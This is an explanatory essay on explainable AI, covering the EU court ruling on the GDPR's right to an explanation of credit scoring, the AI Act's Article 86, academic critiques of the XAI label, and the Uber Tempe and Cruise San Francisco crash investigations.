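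The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the person can then give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, in the preamble.

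Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. That December, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with a paper whose title said that such a right "does not exist" in the regulation. They pointed out that the right appears only in a recital, which is not binding, and that legislators had dropped it from the binding text during drafting. They also objected that the rules cover only decisions made "solely" by automated means, which leaves out many of the systems people worry about.

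In 2017, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought the debate focused too much on the phrase "right to explanation" and too little on what the articles required. They came closest to the approach the Court of Justice took eight years later.

### What the agency has to explain

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents in other languages can mean useful, relevant, important or easy to understand. It treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.

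Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because people could not readily understand them. The formula on the Vienna expert's list would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself. A printout of everything the braking car's network computed would be just as hard to understand.

A vague summary fails because it leaves out what CK needs to contest the decision. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, however complex the calculation. Referring to "equal weighting" of "certain" data does little to identify them. The Court added that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score she received, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result. Under the general right of access in the same article, she could also demand the credit profile and check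 her personal data for errors.

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the agency had really calculated her score in the way it described. The Court of Justice required the explanation to describe what the agency "actually applied", which makes faithfulness, in the sense used here, a legal requirement. But it did not say that CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself.

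### Who gets to see a trade secret

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula may well qualify. Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests have to be weighed case by case.

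If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Secrecy does not normally justify refusing all information. In a case like CK's, a judge might read the formula and the list of other customers' scores, then allow her to see only a description of the factors that lowered her own score.

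This arrangement adds only a little inspection to the disclosure, because the Court asks that body to balance interests and does not require it to rerun the calculation. A judge who wanted to rerun it would probably need an expert, as the Vienna court did. The arrangement also depends on a customer willing to litigate. More than five years passed between the ruling in CK's favour and the judgment that clarified what it entitled her to.

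### "You would have passed if"

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how much her personal data would have had to differ for the result to change. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the scholars who had denied that the right existed, proposed it in 2017 with the computer scientist Chris Russell as a way to explain a decision without explaining the system's internal workings.

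Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income − 5 × debt

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and accepts anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 4.

| Income | Debt | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 60 − 20 | 40 | Refused |
| 35 | 4 | 70 − 20 | 50 | Accepted |
| 30 | 2 | 60 − 10 | 50 | Accepted |
| 32.5 | 3 | 65 − 15 | 50 | Accepted |

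The lender could tell her, "You would have passed with an income of €35,000 or a debt of €2,000." She needs no mathematics to understand this, and it gives her something to aim for. She also learns whether earning more would have helped, which she could not reliably learn from Shapley values. If she owes €2,000 but the lender has recorded €4,000, she has found an error that decided her case and has strong grounds for contesting the refusal.

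The last row of the table shows that the lender can choose what to tell her, because endless combinations of income and debt would reach 50. Researchers usually look for the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how they measure it. Cutting the debt by €2,000 is a smaller change in euros than raising the income by €5,000, but it halves the debt, whereas the income would rise by only a sixth. Counterfactuals can also reveal part of a secret formula. If the applicant knows or guesses that the score is a weighted sum, she can work out from the lender's one sentence that €1,000 of debt counts as much as €2,500 of income.

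She cannot work out whether the rule is lawful. Suppose the pass mark for men is 40. Everything the lender told her would still be true, but a man with the same income and debt would have been accepted. The lender's duty to identify the personal data it used should reveal this, provided that the lender mentions sex. A court should therefore be reluctant to accept a counterfactual about income and debt as the whole explanation.

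She also cannot tell whether the rule is accurate. People who score 40 may pay their bills as reliably as people who score 50. Only the payment records of many customers would show this. To check whether the lender applied the rule fairly, she would need to know whether it had accepted others who scored 40. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores could have helped with that if combined with the decisions that followed. An individual will rarely get such records, but the GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their work.

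Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm want something done about it, and that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy they are looking for. That is true of CK, who wanted a phone contract, but she could hardly have shown that the refusal was mistaken without finding out which assessment the operator had relied on.

### How courts have applied the right

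A credit agency can try to avoid these duties by arguing that it only supplies a number and that the phone company or bank makes the decision. The Court of Justice largely rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Mondaq's *CJEU decides on use of automatically generated scoring values* explains that Article 22 can cover the score itself if a company relies on it and it makes the person ineligible in practice. The Bavarian regional court LG Bayreuth made such reliance easier to prove in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). If a company pays for an agency's scores, the court will presume that the score decisively influenced the company's decision unless there is evidence to the contrary.

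Austria's Federal Administrative Court has since applied the CK judgment to another credit agency, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency had denied making automated decisions, but the court disagreed and held that the agency must explain the procedures and principles it actually applied. A court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to give a consumer an individual explanation of the factors behind a score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*.

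Courts have interpreted the right to an explanation more narrowly in other cases. According to the headnote of a German judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), an agency doesn't have to explain its scoring logic if there was no automated decision under Article 22. The headnote adds that a mere suspicion that the information is incomplete or inaccurate doesn't entitle anyone to more, and that the agency may invoke its trade secret. The rule on suspicion would prevent many people from getting more information, since a customer who has only the agency's own account will rarely have more than a suspicion. Where Article 22 does apply, the rule on trade secrets is hard to reconcile with the CK judgment unless a court or authority has first seen the material and weighed the interests.

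In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered the case of a man who wanted the statistical criteria behind his credit score. He argued that they were his personal data because the credit agency had linked them to his age and place of residence. A lower court had agreed and given the agency four weeks to disclose them, but the higher court overturned that order. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that a score is personal data, but that general statistics do not become personal data just because an agency uses them to calculate one. The court did not decide whether the agency had to disclose the criteria as part of the logic of the decision.

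In the lending example, the multipliers 2 and 5 are not facts about the applicant, so she cannot demand them as her data. But she may still have a claim to some explanation of them under Article 15(1)(h), because a lender that told her nothing about how heavily debt counts would have explained very little.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

A lender can still stay outside Article 22 if an employee genuinely considers the score and makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, does not require the decision to be fully automated. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, applies when a "deployer" (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health,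 safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, apart from those for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The software that brakes a car is not on the list, and vehicle law covers it separately. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it adds most when a person signs off a decision that an AI system has shaped.

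Article 86 fits a case like CK's awkwardly because it is written as if one organisation ran the scoring system and made the decision. In CK's case, the agency ran the system and the phone operator made the decision. Courts will have to settle which of the two owes the explanation and how much detail "main elements" requires. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, which is how the Court of Justice read the GDPR.

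Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems. It gives late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states as reasons for amending the Act. For Annex III systems, the rules on classification and the duties of providers and deployers now begin on 2 December 2027. The amended provisions, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change Article 86 or mention it among the postponed rules, so formally it has applied since August 2026.

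In practice, Article 86 probably gives nobody an enforceable right to an explanation before 2 December 2027, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until then. A further provision appears to exempt any high-risk system already in use by that date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that keeps its old scoring system largely unchanged could remain outside Article 86 indefinitely. Its customers could still rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

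## The case that one label covered too many aims

The word scores that exposed a faulty newsgroup classifier were a success for its developers. Similar scores would have done little for CK, who needed to know which assessment had cost her the phone contract and whether it was right. XAI researchers use the word "explanation" for both. Several critics believe that the shared name has done harm, and their argument has three steps:

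1. People who want explanations differ in who they are, what they want to understand and what they would count as success.
2. A method that works for one of them may therefore be useless to another.
3. Because the methods share a name, success at one aim passes for success at all of them.

The cases so far support steps 1 and 2 well. Step 3 is harder to establish, because it concerns how researchers, buyers and lawmakers reason, and experiments on models can't settle that.

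### Five aims and one pneumonia model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton sorted researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models into five groups: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. One of his examples shows how much these aims differ. Rich Caruana and colleagues had described a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. This matched the data, in which patients with asthma had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively.

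Suppose a doctor receives the explanation "Asthma lowered this patient's risk score," which is faithful to the model and easy to understand. That explanation alone would still not be enough to meet any of Lipton's aims.

| Aim | What someone might ask | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Can doctors leave some decisions to the model? | A comparison of the cases that the model and the doctors get wrong |
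| Causality | Does asthma protect people with pneumonia? | Medical research on patients and their treatment |
| Transferability | Will the predictions hold once the hospital uses them to decide whom to treat first? | A trial under the new conditions |
| Informativeness | Does the model tell a doctor anything she can use? | Her decisions with and without it |
| Fair and ethical decisions | Can a patient whom the hospital sent home challenge the decision? | Reasons that she can check, and someone with the power to change the decision |

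The explanation is still valuable because a doctor who reads it may suspect that something is wrong and discover the effect of the treatment. But a hospital that took it as proof that the model was fair and ready for use would make the mistake the critics describe.

The aims can also conflict. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model. But applicants who know what goes into a score can raise it without becoming more likely to repay. For example, they can improve their debt ratio by getting a higher credit limit and spending the same amount. Lipton points out that this may make the score a worse predictor, so an explanation that helps applicants can harm the lender.

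Lipton argues that such different aims ended up under one label because people ask for interpretability when a model's test score doesn't measure something they care about. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to choose productive people and to do so lawfully and ethically, but only productivity is easy to express as a number. If he is right, the aims have little in common except that accuracy doesn't measure them.

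The word "interpretable" was just as loose when researchers applied it to models. Lipton separates three properties that they had called transparency:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will arrive at a single solution.

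A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, has algorithmic transparency, but nobody could work through one with 10,000 inputs by hand. The weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weakened immunity. Lipton therefore asks anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to say in which sense. For post-hoc explanations, he wants researchers to state an objective and show that the explanation achieves it.

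He also observed that little of the published work addressed how people could contest decisions. He suggested that an explanation would be useful for this only if it made claims that someone could prove false, and if there were a way to change the decision when she did. Few heat maps make such claims or come with a way to change the decision.

### From explanation to trust

Maya Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" (2020) questioned whether people needed the concept. She argued that its definitions were unclear and that people want interpretability for other ends, which they can often achieve without it. For example, a regulator who suspects a lender of discriminating against women can compare how the lender treats men and women with similar finances. This requires data on many applicants, but not an understanding of how the lender's model works.

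In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) find the same reasoning from methods to goals implicit in many publications. The reasoning is that a model lacks some capability, such as explainability, that an XAI algorithm supplies it, and that the capability then brings about a goal, usually trust.

Renftle and colleagues fill in the missing step and show that it is weak, because explainability is neither enough for trust nor necessary for it. A bank employee, for example, might use the explanation to justify a refusal to a customer. The argument requires the customer to find the justification convincing and so come to trust the model, but she may understand it and still think it a terrible reason. She may also trust the bank without any explanation, because of its reputation or past performance.

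Their reconstruction is stronger than the claims in some of the texts they quote. Christoph Molnar's introductory book, for instance, says only that people find it easier to trust a system that explains its decisions. Others make the stronger claim. In 2018, Leilani Gilpin and colleagues wrote that people need explainability to trust black-box methods. Four years later, Gilpin and a different group of co-authors warned that XAI might produce trust without making systems trustworthy.

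Renftle and colleagues examine what XAI algorithms can offer by imagining Alice, whose spam filter has caught an email. She might ask why the filter rejected it, whether the filter works like her old one, or what distinguishes spam from normal email. They conclude that current algorithms can answer only versions of one question, which is how to represent the model as a simple function of inputs that mean something to people. This involves approximating a complicated function with a simple one and translating raw data into meaningful terms. A filter that uses the sender's domain needs almost no translation, while a car that uses camera images needs a lot. Alice's last question is about email itself, and the filter may be bad at telling spam from normal email.

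### What researchers and practitioners test

If the label misleads people, the effect might be visible in researchers' habits. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

| What the paper claimed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method | 77% |
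| A concrete benefit, such as debugging or better performance | 76% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

Some papers can support a claimed benefit without studying users, so the gap between the 76% that claimed a benefit and the 11% that studied users is less serious than it looks. Researchers who use an explanation method to make a model more accurate, for example, can measure the accuracy directly. A paper can also have a clear aim without a mathematical definition. A greater concern is that researchers test faithfulness much more often than usefulness, because a faithful explanation may not help a clinician or a customer.

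The figures are also rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. A 12% error rate could change a figure of 11% considerably, and 25 answers are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Their sample doesn't quite fit their own definition of XAI, which shows how hard it is to decide what belongs in the field. They reserve the term for post-hoc methods, but only a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes, while half were mainly about models that are interpretable by construction.

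Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners is closer to evidence for step 3. Each respondent described one recent project and could name several goals for its explanations. The two most common goals were understanding data and increasing trust, while 18 respondents named debugging and 3 named compliance with regulations. They gave 61 answers in total, so many expected the explanations in one project to serve more than one purpose. When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, only 4 mentioned a user study. At least 16 of the 20 who hoped to increase trust did not mention one, although some may have studied trust separately.

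Of the 34 people surveyed, 24 worked at universities and 6 in industry, so we can't infer much about banks or insurers from the small number concerned with regulations. The survey shows that people pursue several aims at once without testing each, but it can't establish that the label caused this, since ease of use and lack of time would have the same effect.

### When failure spreads too

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Saleh Afroogh and 48 co-authors, makes the most drastic recommendation, which is to move on from XAI altogether. It describes researchers pursuing incompatible goals under one term, with some seeking users' trust and others seeking better debugging or accountability to regulators.

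Yet Afroogh and colleagues choose one of those goals, users' trust, as their primary standard. They follow what they take to be DARPA's approach and treat help with debugging as a secondary benefit. XAI does badly by this standard. They cite a review of 34 XAI systems that found most of the explanations shallow, and studies in which people trusted placebo explanations about as much as genuine ones. But if XAI never had a single goal, poor results on trust can't show that the whole field has failed. They make the mistake in step 3 in reverse, by treating failure at one aim as failure at all of them.

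Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to verify and certify what AI systems do, in place of explanations for users. They compare this to paracetamol. Scientists don't fully understand how it works, but people have taken it safely for decades because trials showed that it was effective. Trials are the right kind of evidence for an approval authority, but they would not have helped CK, because a scoring system can be accurate for most customers and still use the wrong data about one of them. Afroogh and colleagues also admit that certification could create bottlenecks and that powerful interests could control it.

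They would keep many existing methods, but rename the work "model-centered interpretability" and reserve it mainly for developers and researchers. That would discourage people from treating a heat map as a fact about disease. But the name would still cover decision trees, LIME, SHAP and the study of individual neurons, so it would need to be subdivided too.

### A map can be incomplete and true

They also argue that XAI can't give users explanations of black boxes that are both true and useful. A faithful account of a complex model, they claim, is too complicated for most people, while a simple account is incomplete or false.

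They also put this formally. Let M₁ be the black box and M₂ a simpler model that explains it. If M₂ matches M₁ completely, then M₁ is interpretable after all and M₂ is unnecessary. If the match is incomplete, we need a third model to explain how M₁ and M₂ are related, then a fourth, and so on without end.

This argument treats an incomplete account as an unfaithful one, although the paper's glossary defines completeness and faithfulness separately. An explanation can leave out most of a model and still be accurate about the part it describes. Suppose a lender's model has 300 inputs, and the lender tells an applicant, "You would have passed if your debt had been €2,000 lower." That sentence omits almost everything about the model, but it is true if the model accepts her when the lender lowers that one figure and changes nothing else. The lender can check this by running the model once, without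 a third model, so the check doesn't start an endless series.

The other half of the dilemma is not a problem either. If a method finds a simple model that matches the black box completely, it has succeeded, because nobody knew beforehand that a simple version existed.

A map depends on its readers knowing what it leaves out. Most people know that a street map omits the sewers, but few people who see a list of feature scores know which reference the scores depend on. Some questions may also have no short, true answer. Even a true answer can be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map doesn't help her decide what to do about it.

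### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin has a more practical objection to post-hoc explanations. In a 2019 article, she urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that imitates a black box will be wrong about some decisions, and the person affected can't tell whether hers is one of them. Afroogh and colleagues, who draw on Rudin's work, add that such imitations tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where people most want an explanation. They also describe an explanation that suggested a criminal-justice model depended on race. The model more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

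Many people accept that risk because they assume interpretable models are less accurate, as DARPA's trade-off chart suggested. Rudin denies that this is generally true. When the data consist of meaningful items, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. An analyst who can follow a model may also find and correct errors in the data, making the model more accurate.

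Her best-known example is a rival to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. An algorithm that she and her colleagues developed produced three rules with similar accuracy on data from Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for anyone who is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

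A defendant can read these rules and object if the court has counted someone else's offence. He can also see that his age and sex count against him. Being able to read the rules makes them easy to argue about, but they can still be unfair.

Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like bail and lending, where the inputs mean something on their own. It is much weaker for a car's camera, because no short list of rules about individual pixels will find a pedestrian. In one case from Lipton's own research, linear models came close to a neural network's performance only after heavy engineering of the inputs, which made them hard to interpret. Rudin and colleagues have built a more interpretable network that assesses mammograms by comparing them with other cases. But Rudin also co-wrote the position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which favors interpretable models where they are feasible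 and accepts that nobody yet knows how to build large language models that way.

Their survey contains a little evidence that supports her view. Nine further respondents had used only interpretable models, and seven of them reported significant help, compared with 15 of the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. But the nine may have had easier problems. Interpretable models also don't serve every aim. A readable version of the pneumonia model would show the rule about asthma, but a doctor would still have to supply the reason for it.

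### Reasons to keep the label

Broad labels are normal in research, and they may do no harm as long as each aim has its own test. "Cancer research" covers cell biology, surgery and screening, and few people would take a better surgical technique as evidence that screening saves lives. XAI has difficulty meeting that condition, since 15 of the 34 people in the survey said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation.

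The label also attracted funding and people. DARPA's programme brought psychologists and machine-learning researchers together under it, and a narrower name such as "feature attribution" would hardly have drawn the same group. This broad appeal was a good reason to use the label in 2016, but it doesn't help anyone judge a method.

Karimi, who is also one of the co-authors of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argues that the aims have more in common than the critics think, because causal models can serve them all. A structural causal model consists of variables, equations for how each depends on the others, and probabilities for outside influences. A much simplified version for the pneumonia patients, with invented numbers, needs only two equations:

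risk of death = 10% + (5% × asthma) − (8% × intensive treatment)

intensive treatment = asthma

Patients without asthma have a 10% risk of death. Asthma adds 5 percentage points and intensive treatment subtracts 8, so patients with asthma, who receive that treatment, have a 7% risk. A model trained only to predict deaths from past records would rank them as safer. The causal model can also predict that their risk would rise to 15% if the hospital acted on that ranking and withdrew the treatment.

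Karimi offers proofs that the true causal model is enough to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions, and that any other model will get at least one of them wrong. The proofs establish less than they may seem to, because both results follow directly from his premises. He defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives, which makes that model sufficient by definition. He also assumes that any two candidate models differ on at least one of the six questions, so any model other than the true one must get an answer wrong. Karimi presents the result as an ideal for researchers to approximate, and acknowledges that they can rarely find the true model in practice.

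The pneumonia example also involves two causal models, one of the patients and one of the software. In the software model, asthma does lower the score. Karimi's scheme allows for both models, but a doctor and a developer would still need different experiments. A court also can't learn from a causal model whether the cause of a refusal was lawful. The scheme sorts questions well, but it doesn't remove the differences between aims that underlie the critics' objection.

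Moshkovitz and colleagues want to keep the field but improve its foundations. They want each paper to define its aim precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a real use and evaluate the explanation with people in that setting. Their example of a claim that is too vague is "helps trust". They don't think XAI can rely on the precedent of deep learning, which succeeded first and acquired its theory later, because deep learning had a clear sign of progress in the accuracy of its predictions and XAI has no such sign.

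If the critics are right that XAI covers too many aims, no single measure can show its progress. Moshkovitz and colleagues seem undecided about this. They reject one universal benchmark, but they list what the "ImageNet" of XAI would be as an open problem. Separate benchmarks for debugging, reliance and contestation would fit their argument better.

### Where mechanistic interpretability stands

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal parts, such as its neurons and layers, combine to produce an output. It was the main subject of 19% of the 617 papers, slightly more than feature attribution at 18%, so it matters whether the criticisms of XAI apply to it.

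Moshkovitz and colleagues count research on the insides of models as XAI, but they mainly criticize methods that promise to help particular users, rather than internal research that aims at scientific understanding. Afroogh and colleagues place this research outside XAI, as a legitimate study of models that doesn't claim to explain the world. Karimi calls it a successful form of causal discovery within the network, but adds that people can't keep track of billions of small parts unless researchers group them into larger ones.

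If the label covers all research meant to make AI systems understandable to people, mechanistic interpretability belongs under it, even though those people are mostly specialists. The critics' warning applies within this research too. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, which researchers then try to name. A developer might want to use those features to change the model's behavior, but Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders did worse at this than simpler methods. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported negative results on practical tasks and made its sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Those results don't show that the features are useless to a scientist who wants to know how a network represents what it has learned.

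## Three crashes and the records that explained them

In three crashes involving automated driving, investigators and lawyers could use records the car had made at the time to investigate what happened and who should answer for it. In two of the cases, the hard part was getting the company to provide the records or an honest account of them.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Much of its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), relies on data that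 Uber handed over, including a playback of the last seconds.

The car's modular software labelled each object, predicted its path and planned around it. The investigators' timeline, shortened here, shows what the software recorded about the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Detected her for the first time, by radar |
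| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Started a new track, from lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Started again after the change of label |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept the label long enough to use its history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | Started again at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Started again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept the label |
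| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registered an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, and braked after it.

The software had detected the woman early enough, but it took more than four seconds to predict that she would be fully in the car's path. Her successive positions would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it ignored her earlier positions and predicted her path from what an object of the new kind usually does. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It never labelled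 her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software registered an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The software was supposed to check the hazard during that second while the operator took control, but it did not warn her that the delay had begun. Uber told investigators that it had worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not merely to reduce the force of the impact.

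The lost tracking history probably mattered more than the delay. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its build-up to 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. Only 1.2 seconds remained. Even if the car had started braking at once, it would have hit the woman at more than 30 mph within those limits, so it had to predict her path sooner to avoid her.

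Investigators could not have learned all this from the log alone. In the log, the predicted path goes back to "stationary" when the label changes, but they needed a description of the design to know that this was a rule rather than a coincidence. They also learned from the design and from Uber's and Volvo's accounts of it that Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies.

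Other findings came from interviews, company policies and a camera facing the operator. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The camera showed the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked such videos caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. But these checks were infrequent, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

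The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and streaming companies' records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Her explanation needed to be checked against records, as would a machine's explanation of its own behavior.

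Investigators also had reason to be careful with the video of the road. The woman appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. When police repeated the drive at the same time of night with an officer in similar clothing, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. Anyone who relied on the video alone might have concluded that no driver could have avoided the crash. The data on the car's movements were easier to trust because Volvo's own modules had recorded some of the same measurements, and the two sets agreed.

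The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB does not decide who is legally liable or who should be punished, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

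Nobody needed a heat map or any other post-hoc explanation for this. The timeline doesn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, and feature attribution might have helped Uber's developers find out. But the software will sometimes mislabel objects, and a safe design has to cope when it does. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay. None of these changes required knowing why the labels had been wrong.

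### San Francisco: what Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman (2024), combines their timelines.

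The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later. About a twentieth of a second after that, it moved off again. Its software had registered a side impact, and after a side impact it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error, it did not accept the spot as a place to stop. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

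Her body held back one of the wheels, and the software stopped the car because the wheel sensors disagreed, not because it had detected her. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

As in Tempe, the software had trouble classifying the pedestrian consistently. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging because, after a collision, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian. Its mistake about her position did matter, because it led the software to classify the collision as a side impact. Investigators again needed to know the design, since someone with only the log might have blamed the dragging on the inconsistent labels.

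Experts can agree on the timeline but disagree about what the car should have done. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking 0.78 seconds before the impact to miss the woman, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. She landed in the car's lane at that moment, so even a computer would have had no time to recognise her. Any argument that the car could have avoided her therefore depends on earlier warnings, and Koopman finds several. The car had tracked her as she stopped in the next lane with the Nissan approaching, and its camera captured the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the second impact. Before that, the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that this may have broken a California rule requiring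 drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

His criticism is reasonable, since companies promote automated cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. Exponent itself judged the car's second movement by a human standard and found that it failed, because an attentive driver would have investigated before driving on. But outsiders can check only part of Exponent's reasoning. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, criticised the public version as heavily redacted and described Exponent as known for working with defendants.

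Cruise had the evidence of the dragging within hours. Dan Luu, a software engineer, gives the sequence in his published notes on the law firm's report. A 45-second video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28. At 3:45, an engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had driven on after stopping. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise briefed officials later that day.

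According to the law firm, Cruise intended to inform officials by playing the full video and waiting for their questions. None of its staff pointed out the dragging. In the meetings with the mayor's office, the federal regulator NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

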